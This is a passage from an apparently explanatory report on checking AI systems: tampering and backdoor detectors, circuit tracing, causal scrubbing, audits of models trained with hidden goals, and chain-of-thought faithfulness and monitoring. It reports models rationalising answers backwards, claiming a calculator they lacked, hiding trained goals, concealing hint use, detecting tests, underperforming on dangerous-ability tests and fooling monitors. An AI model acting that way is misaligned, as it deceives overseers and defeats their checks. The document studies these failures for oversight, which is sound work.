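|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, people would have to investigate more than 500 alarms for each real one. In a test with equal numbers of honest and tampered actions, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

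Tests often use equal numbers of inputs with and without a trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tests a detector on 100 prompts with a trigger and 100 without for each kind of backdoor. This is a reasonable way to see whether a method works at all, but it cannot show that the rate of false alarms is very low. If a detector flagged none of 100 clean prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The language-model tests of functional attribution used 313 clean prompts, which would lower that limit to about 1% if none were flagged.

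A high AUROC is also less useful when tampering is rare. At an AUROC of 0.999, an average of 0.1% of honest actions score higher than a tampered one. Among a million actions, that is about 1,000 honest actions. At an AUROC of 0.95, it is about 50,000.

A second detector could reduce the number of false alarms if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it examines only the cases flagged by the first detector, catches 95% of the tampered ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. If the two detectors' errors are independent, about 90 real alarms and 500 false ones remain, so 15% of the alarms are real. But Johnston and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the performance of different activation-based detectors, which suggests they detected much the same differences. Attribution-based detectors were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60.

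Functional attribution may be a better second check because it does not read activations, although its researchers have not yet measured how independent its errors are. Each case takes 12 seconds, so checking the 50,000 alarms from the first detector would take about a week on one graphics processor, even for a model as small as Gemma 2 2B.

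## Tracing the computation that produced an answer

A detector can flag unusual processing without showing what the model was doing. To find that out, an investigator has to read the steps of the computation from the network in terms a person can follow. Anthropic presented one method for this, circuit tracing, in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

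### From activations to a graph

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a separate component, called a cross-layer transcoder, which uses units called features to imitate the MLPs, the blocks that process information at each word. Training penalises the transcoder for using many features at once, and the resulting features often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each word.

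Substituting the features for the MLPs produces a "replacement model", which is easier to interpret than the original but behaves somewhat differently. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original about half the time, on a sample that left out the easiest predictions. To study a single prompt, the researchers add corrections wherever the features don't reproduce the MLPs' output, and fix the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, at their original values. The replacement then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. But nobody can interpret the corrections, and the replacement can match the original on one prompt while computing the answer differently.

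The researchers then draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features, words of the prompt, corrections and possible outputs. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ · *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*ₛ is how active *s* is and *w* is the weight of the connection. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose "Texas" contributes 2 and "capital" contributes 3 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". Its input is 5, and without "Texas" it would be 3.

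Even a short prompt can produce a diagram with millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers group related features by hand to make the diagram small enough to read.

This graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

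For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows "Dallas" activating "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku gave other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it gave "Sacramento". This is the same kind of intervention as taking the diamond out of the vault to see whether the image changes. The graph also contained a direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

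### A calculation and a rationalisation

Lindsey and colleagues also used circuit tracing to check whether Haiku's chain of thought matched the calculation behind it. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku computing the square root of 64, and Haiku got the right answer.

Another problem required cos(23423), which Haiku cannot compute directly. In one version, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so Haiku was probably guessing.

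In another version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, then multiplied it by 5 to get 4. (The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.755.) In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the fact that Haiku was about to multiply by 5. Haiku had divided 4 by 5 to find a value that would lead to the user's answer.

The square root and the cosine both look like ordinary calculation steps in the text, but Haiku's value for the square root depends on the question, while its value for the cosine depends on the answer the user suggested. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku moved away from answering 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, Haiku's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion. On the square root problem, it always ended at the correct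 answer, despite some second-guessing.

This is good evidence that Haiku worked backwards in the cosine problem. It is weaker evidence that circuit tracing would expose such reasoning in general, because the researchers chose an artificial example and had a clear idea of what they would find. They also could not explain why Haiku used the suggestion. The reason probably involves how attention picked out the user's 4, which the method does not explain because it takes attention patterns as given.

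### What circuit tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among these successes. Even in these cases, it explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

The tests of the graphs also have limits. Ameisen and colleagues compared how the replacement model and the original model responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The procedure for altering a feature also guarantees some agreement between graph and model, because it blocks certain indirect effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

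Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The model had learned from invented documents that the reward models used to train AI systems have odd preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to satisfy some of these preferences without revealing that it was doing so. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature representing the preferences that was active on all 100 short messages they presented in a chat format, but on only one when they presented the same messages as plain text.

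The model often added a rhyme about its own poem. This was one of the supposed preferences, but the model had never been trained to act on it. Suppressing the related features cut the probability of the rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The features mattered much less when the model recommended chocolate for a soup, a habit it had been trained in directly. That recommendation came mostly through a separate route that made the model mention chocolate whenever the subject was recipes. The same model could therefore satisfy a reward model's preference either because of a general goal or out of habit.

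The researchers knew the hidden goal before they started. They warn that with an unfamiliar model, there would be a very significant chance of missing the computation that mattered. If circuit tracing finds nothing wrong, an overseer should be only slightly more confident that the model is safe.

### Causal scrubbing

Altering a few features tests only a few arrows in a graph. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a method meant to test a whole explanation and score it with a single number.

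An explanation specifies which parts of a network matter for some behaviour and what each part represents. If the explanation is correct, swapping certain activations should be harmless. For example, if a part represents only whether a number is greater than 3, its activations on any two inputs where the number is greater than 3 should be interchangeable. If a part is irrelevant, its activation should be replaceable with its activation on any other input. Causal scrubbing makes all of these swaps together, choosing the replacements at random, and measures how well the network still performs.

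Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers and reports whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. Suppose each number is a die roll and the network is always right. The proposed explanation is that part A tests the first number, part B tests the second, part D outputs "yes" if either test succeeds, and part C is irrelevant.

The correct answer for the input (5, 2, 1) is "yes". Under this explanation, we can replace A's activation with the one from (4, 1, 6), because 5 and 4 are both greater than 3. We can replace B's with the one from (6, 3, 2), because neither 2 nor 3 is greater than 3. C's can come from any input. D still receives one success and one failure, so it still outputs "yes". If the explanation is right, the network's accuracy stays at 100% however many such swaps we make.

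Now suppose somebody proposes that only A matters. B's activation can then come from any input. If the first number is greater than 3, the output is still always right. If it isn't, the output depends on B's random activation, which is right half the time. The overall accuracy is

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%

That sounds respectable, but "yes" is the correct answer three-quarters of the time, so shuffling the correct answers at random would still give an accuracy of 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. The share of the network's performance that the second explanation recovers is

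(75 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5) = 1/3

Redwood Research used the same kind of scale but measured the network's loss instead of its accuracy. It tested an explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. Versions covering different parts of the calculation recovered 88% and 84% of the loss, and the combined version recovered 72%. More specific explanations permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. The researchers also tested the standard explanation of how a two-layer language model continues a sequence it has seen before. That explanation recovered only 35%, but the figure rose to 86% after they allowed information to flow along additional paths.

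### Why swap activations instead of deleting them?

A more common test is to set part of a network to zero and see whether performance drops. But a network may depend on a part's usual output even if that output carries no information about the question.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons that mattered when a small language model answered questions about capital cities but did not carry information about the specific capital. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. That result alone could suggest that the neurons were important for knowing the capitals, but their activations were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with activations from other capital questions hardly changed anything.

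Causal scrubbing avoids this mistake, but it can still pass a false explanation. If every die in the example above landed on 1 or 6, "greater than 3" and "even" would permit the same swaps, so the test would give both the same result. An explanation can also score too well by leaving out a part of the network that works against the behaviour.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy model. He recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform a practical task, such as detecting measurement tampering.

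### When incompatible explanations all pass

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test them. One network computed the XOR of two inputs, which can be done in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

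The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, subsets of the network that could do the whole job alone, and found 85 that made no errors. They could interpret each circuit as a sequence of logical steps in an average of 536 ways, which gives about 45,500 explanations.

They then tried the opposite approach, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for parts that might carry them out. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. This test resembles the feature swaps in the Dallas example. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

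Most of these explanations are incompatible with each other because they assign different algorithms to the same behaviour or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced that number, but only up to a point.

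This matters most to an overseer if the competing explanations disagree about something like whether the user's hint determined the answer. The overseer then couldn't choose which explanation to act on just because one had passed a test.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. This may be enough for an engineer fixing a known fault, but an overseer needs predictions about untested situations, where explanations that agree on every test can differ.

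Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different algorithm just because it uses one more neuron. They see more promise in stricter standards drawn from the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* (2025) develops as a foundation for such research. Under these standards, an explanation must account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

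Circuits that look different may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits that five language models used to continue a sequence from earlier in the prompt, varying how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

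This fits the earlier point that one mechanism can vary in its details, but it does not show that competing explanations are always harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found using different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable.

Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, and whose intermediate step is Simba, the main character. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character usually made "Simba" a more likely answer than "Scar". But in 17 of the 28 chains of questions where this worked, two separate groups among the 12 neurons could each change the answer without the other. These alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer had been low. An investigator who correctly identifies a group of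 neurons as a cause of an answer may therefore be wrong to call it the only cause.

### Scores on models with known secrets

Shlegeris's practical standard requires models whose hidden behaviours the researchers already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examines a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right.

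| Tools available to the investigator | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that prompts the model to write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that writes the openings of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that adjusts the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

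The three best tools in the benchmark do not read the model's internals. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. These tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the investigator. The investigator used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to guess correctly from the evidence. A better investigator might learn more from the same tools, but these results give little reason to expect that access to a model's internals will make an audit succeed.

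Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method that turns activations directly into text. It uses two modified copies of the model being studied. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

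Anthropic tested this method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Earlier tools had helped auditors mainly by leading them to the training data responsible, so the auditors in this test had no access to that data. They discovered the motivation 12–15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools.

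The descriptions can also be false. They sometimes mention phrases that do not appear in the conversation, which is easy to check, but a false statement about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. The method takes too much computation to apply to every word of a long transcript, because it generates hundreds of words or word pieces for each activation.

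### The case for calibrated verification

If explanations of a model's internals are so incomplete, perhaps nobody should wait for them before deciding whether to use it. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that permission to use an AI system should depend instead on what they call calibrated verification. Under this approach, a system may be used in a particular setting only if six conditions hold:

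- the permission covers a clearly defined use;
- someone independent can check the outputs;
- someone monitors performance after release;
- a named person or organisation is responsible;
- people affected by a decision can challenge it;
- there are rules for withdrawing permission.

Each condition scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, and the lowest score decides the result. A system that meets five of the six averages 0.83, but its lowest score is 0, so it does not get permission. Konrad and colleagues chose this rule so that meeting some conditions could not make up for failing another.

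They compare this to how societies license surgeons, which requires no theory of what happens in a surgeon's brain. Societies rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to revoke a licence. They also point out that AI systems can be good at one task and poor at a similar one, so permission should apply to a specific use and not to a model in general. In one experiment, management consultants using AI did better on many tasks, but on one task beyond the system's abilities they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. An explanation of the model's internals would not replace monitoring in such cases. Yet of 692 medical AI devices approved in the United States, only 62 had a planned study of how they performed after release.

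This argument is convincing when mistakes eventually become visible, as when a diagnosis proves wrong or a borrower repays a loan that the system predicted would default. It is much less convincing for measurement tampering. The vault's security system could meet all six conditions, with a defined use, independent inspectors, continuous monitoring, a responsible owner, an appeals process and a rule for shutting it down, while the inspectors watched a looped recording, because monitoring by results checks only outcomes.

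Verification by performance would also miss a system that behaves well only when it is being tested. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, and that models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They recommend using many kinds of evaluator and recording their disagreements. This helps if some evaluators catch what others miss, but not if the system behaves the same way in all their tests. Withdrawing a system's permission after its first serious failure works only if someone is still able to do so.

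Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive goals, but argue that understanding a problem does not mean being able to correct it. In one clinical study, there was a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazard information inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it. But an overseer who only has to decide whether to accept an output does not need to correct the model. For that decision, the study supports inspecting the internals, because they revealed hazards that the output did not.

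Konrad and colleagues include evidence about a system's internals among the kinds an evaluator should consider, but none of their six conditions requires it. A system could therefore get permission without anyone examining its internals. Requiring such evidence as a seventh condition would be difficult at present, because no available method can show that a model has no hidden reasons.

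## Testing an agent's reasons by changing its circumstances

An overseer who cannot read an agent's reasons from its activations can change the situation and see whether the agent still acts the same way. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were sure to grow anyway. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use this idea to formally define intention in machines as well as people.

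### When an agent intends an outcome

Suppose an agent takes action *a*, which causes outcome *o*. Now suppose some other action *a*′ were guaranteed to cause *o* too. If that guarantee would make *a*′ just as good for the agent as *a*, then the agent intended *o*.

For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to Bob and losing the garage costs him 20, so burning it is worth 80. We can then work out what leaving the garage alone would be worth to him with various guarantees:

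| Guaranteed if Bob leaves the garage alone | Value of leaving it alone | Value of burning it | Did Bob intend this outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 80 | |
| He gets the insurance payment | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 0 | 80 | No |

If Bob were sure to be paid anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire. But if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would want to start the fire as much as before. He therefore didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew he would.

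This definition of intention is narrow. A broader one, indirect intent, also includes side effects that the agent knows are almost certain. Under the narrow definition, an AI system could knowingly damage something while pursuing its goal without intending the damage, so an overseer who cares about harm has to check for side effects separately.

The definition does include means. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and prevent its own shutdown until it has finished. It intends all of these steps, because it could skip any step that was sure to happen anyway. In the same sense, a system that tampers with a camera to get a good rating intends to change the picture.

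People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get the tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she could keep her money and still get one of the benefits, that would be worth only 4, so she would still give, and no single benefit passes the simple test. Keeping her money and getting any two would be worth 8, so she would stop giving. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that pass together, and count an outcome as intended if it belongs to one of them. All three benefits count as intended. The charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, does not, because any passing set that includes it would still pass without it.

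In a harder case from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but few people would say he intended to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Under the definition, he didn't intend this either, because the definition uses the agent's own model of the world. As far as Louis knows, the pedestrian is a stranger whose death would gain him nothing. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own causal model.

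Louis resembles Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and lets go out of nerves. But the climber is not mistaken about anything. He knows that loosening his hold will drop the man, and if the man were sure to fall anyway, holding on would be just as good for him. If we treat letting go as his decision, the definition implies that he intended the fall. We can avoid that conclusion only if we already know that he never decided to let go. We can therefore use the definition to identify which outcomes were the reasons for a decision, but not to establish that a movement was a decision.

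The general version compares policies instead of single actions. Let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative, *U* the agent's utility and *Y* a set of outcomes. The agent intended the outcomes in *Y* if, for some π̂,

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with *Y* as it would be under π]

and no smaller set would do. Like a path-specific objective, this calculation scores one choice while holding some variables at the values they would have after another. An agent can intend an outcome only if arrows in the causal graph lead from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility, which is also the condition for an instrumental control incentive.

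### Two recommenders with the same watch-time

A recommendation system can show each user a comedy, a drama or something addictive. Half of the users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the system knows each user's preference. Users watch anything that matches their preference and anything addictive. The system earns 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

Two policies earn the maximum reward. One matches each user's preference, and the other always shows addictive content. An outcome check cannot distinguish them because both produce the same watch-time. Asking whether the system intended people to watch does not distinguish them either, because both systems did. In each case, any other policy would be just as good if users were sure to watch regardless.

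To separate them, the overseer has to change the route. Suppose users become immune to addictive content and watch only what matches their preference:

| Policy | Watch-time with ordinary users | Watch-time with immune users |
|---|---|---|
| Match the user's preference | 1 | 1 |
| Always show addictive content | 1 | 0 |

A system that had been showing addictive content now has to change its policy to keep its reward, while one that was already matching preferences does not.

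This test catches a system that relies on addiction, but it does not show that the other system would avoid it. Because the two policies are tied, a system that optimizes only for watch-time might have selected the helpful one by chance. An overseer could check this by making addictive content produce slightly more watch-time, say 1.1 instead of 1, and seeing whether the system switches.

The example also shows why the definition has to depend on particular circumstances. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which counts as watching, but the system doesn't intend this because they would have "watched" whatever it showed them. Under an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which is based on the best possible outcome, the system could intend to bring about watching only when the user fell asleep.

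### Tests on a game player and a language model

Ward and colleagues apply a behavioural version of the definition to real systems. If an agent changes what it does once an outcome is guaranteed, they take that as evidence that it intended the outcome. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs through a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, though its training score would have suggested otherwise. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course to collect them.

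Another test of the method used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin for anyone who wasn't allergic. This suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

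In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user mentioned bananas, then stopped. When the user mentioned apples instead, it kept hinting, which shows that it was not just reacting to any mention of fruit. When the researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

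The test gave an awkward result for GPT-4, which translated a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, and refused because the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or naming the explosive may have changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4.

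Inferring intention from behaviour relies on an assumption that Ward and colleagues call robust optimality. A robustly optimal agent chooses the best policy for its goal after every possible change to its environment. They prove that the behavioural test then agrees with the original definition of intention, provided that the agent drops its old policy whenever an alternative becomes equally good. In one half of the proof, the agent switches policies when an outcome is guaranteed. The new policy must be at least as good as the old one, because a robustly optimal agent wouldn't switch to a worse policy, and this meets the definition's condition for having intended the outcome.

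Real agents can violate this assumption. An agent that acts out of habit may carry on after its goal has been met, and so seem to have had no intention. An agent that reacts to irrelevant details may seem to have intentions it lacks. Ward and colleagues consider GPT-4 approximately robust because it adapts to many kinds of task, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models fit the assumption. The agent must also believe the guarantee. If it suspects that the ambulance is part of a test, its answer may reveal more about how it behaves in tests than about why it gave the first answer.

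### Hints and what a chain of thought admits

Researchers can test a stated reason in much the same way. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. They call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

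The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues. They used six types of hint, including a suggestion from the user and an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which built on their method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where hints led to higher reward. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

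Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases. A model's faithfulness rate is the share of its switches in which the chain of thought mentioned the hint's influence. Young measured this rate in two ways. One used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

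| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
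| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored almost twice as high as in the earlier experiment, which Young suggests is due to his more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model. His own results also depend heavily on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one measure and seventh by the other. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the word search and panel found an admission in 97.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in only 53.9%. A model that mentions the professor and then argues for the same answer on other grounds can pass the word search and fail the stricter test. These percentages are therefore better for comparing models under one method than for estimating how honest any model is.

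The type of hint made a consistent difference. By the stricter measure, models admitted using a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but admitted following an answer they had supposedly given in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. The number of parameters a model used for each word hardly predicted its score.

An overseer who sees only the final answer also loses most of the evidence. In a rougher count based on keywords, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers. Young describes this as suppression, though a short final answer may leave out most of the reasoning simply because it is short.

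Hint experiments can also misclassify individual cases. With four options, a model that switches its answer at random will pick the hinted one a third of the time, and it will look unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more generally that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that word searches can make the opposite error, since a model may mention a hint that did not influence it.

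### Reasoning that a model has to write down

A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything about it. Sabotage or a long deception would take more reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests whether such reasoning is harder to leave out of the chain of thought. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad the model needs for difficult work, and asks whether an overseer can learn enough from it.

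METR gave three models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, which made lucky guesses very unlikely. The 131 clues ranged from the answer itself to puzzles. One clue was a note in a program's records giving the answer as the length of a certain phrase plus 4,002. For each clue, METR estimated how likely the model was to work it out without writing any reasoning.

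METR also used two standards of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This fails the strict standard because the model's account of where the calculation came from is false, but it passes the relaxed standard because an overseer can see every major step.

Models often failed the strict standard, even with complicated clues. But METR found only three runs that plausibly failed the relaxed standard, out of 21,272 in which the models could not use the clue without writing out their reasoning. A separate model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue. It did nearly as well when the clue was simple and the tested model did not mention it, presumably because an answer without a real solution is suspicious.

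The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest runs. If only one run in 1,000 used a clue, about one in 40 flagged runs would have actually used one. METR had to write an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, since the models otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That prompt may have made the models more willing to discuss the clues. The results held up under modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning, but a model that had learned to hide its reasoning in training would be a harder test.

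*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without saying so at well above the baseline rate, but for hints that required calculation, the rate was about the same as the baseline. The low disclosure rates in hint experiments are therefore a poor guide to whether an overseer would notice a complicated plan. They are more relevant to influences that require no working out, such as a wish to agree with the user.

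Developers can also measure whether a chain of thought would be useful to a reader. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score chains of thought on legibility, meaning whether a person can follow them, and coverage, meaning whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. The researchers propose using these scores to notice when a change in training makes reasoning less readable, but say the scores do not replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor.

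### When the monitor is the weak point

Even an accurate chain of thought helps only if the overseer can judge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on analyses of security flaws in code in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They found a direction in one model's activations associated with identifying a flaw. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the step stated in the chain of thought was connected to the answer.

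A jury of three OpenAI models then marked each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, yet it agreed with human markers only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by marking every analysis "correct". In one case the jury accepted a coherent but wrong explanation of how hidden characters could make a program overrun its memory. The explanation was wrong because all the functions involved stop reading at the same character.

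Li and colleagues also ran a hint experiment in which a monitor correctly classified all 22 cases by whether the model had given in to a false claim of expert support. The final answers alone were enough to classify the cases, so this success was no evidence about the reasoning. They recommend that researchers state separately whether they have tested the link from the model's computation to its chain of thought, the link from the chain of thought to the answer, and the monitor's ability to use the information it receives. Better monitors would have helped in the security test but would not show that the reasoning was faithful.

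### Using an explanation to predict the next decision

Planting a hint tests whether a model's explanation mentions that one influence. A broader test is whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do when the circumstances change. If a model's explanation for rejecting a loan is the applicant's debts, we should expect the model to approve a similar applicant without debts.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted its decision on a similar case that differed in at most two or so details. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

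(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, and the conclusions were the same when the predictors saw chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had made the same decision. This suggests that models know something about their own decision-making that an outsider doesn't.

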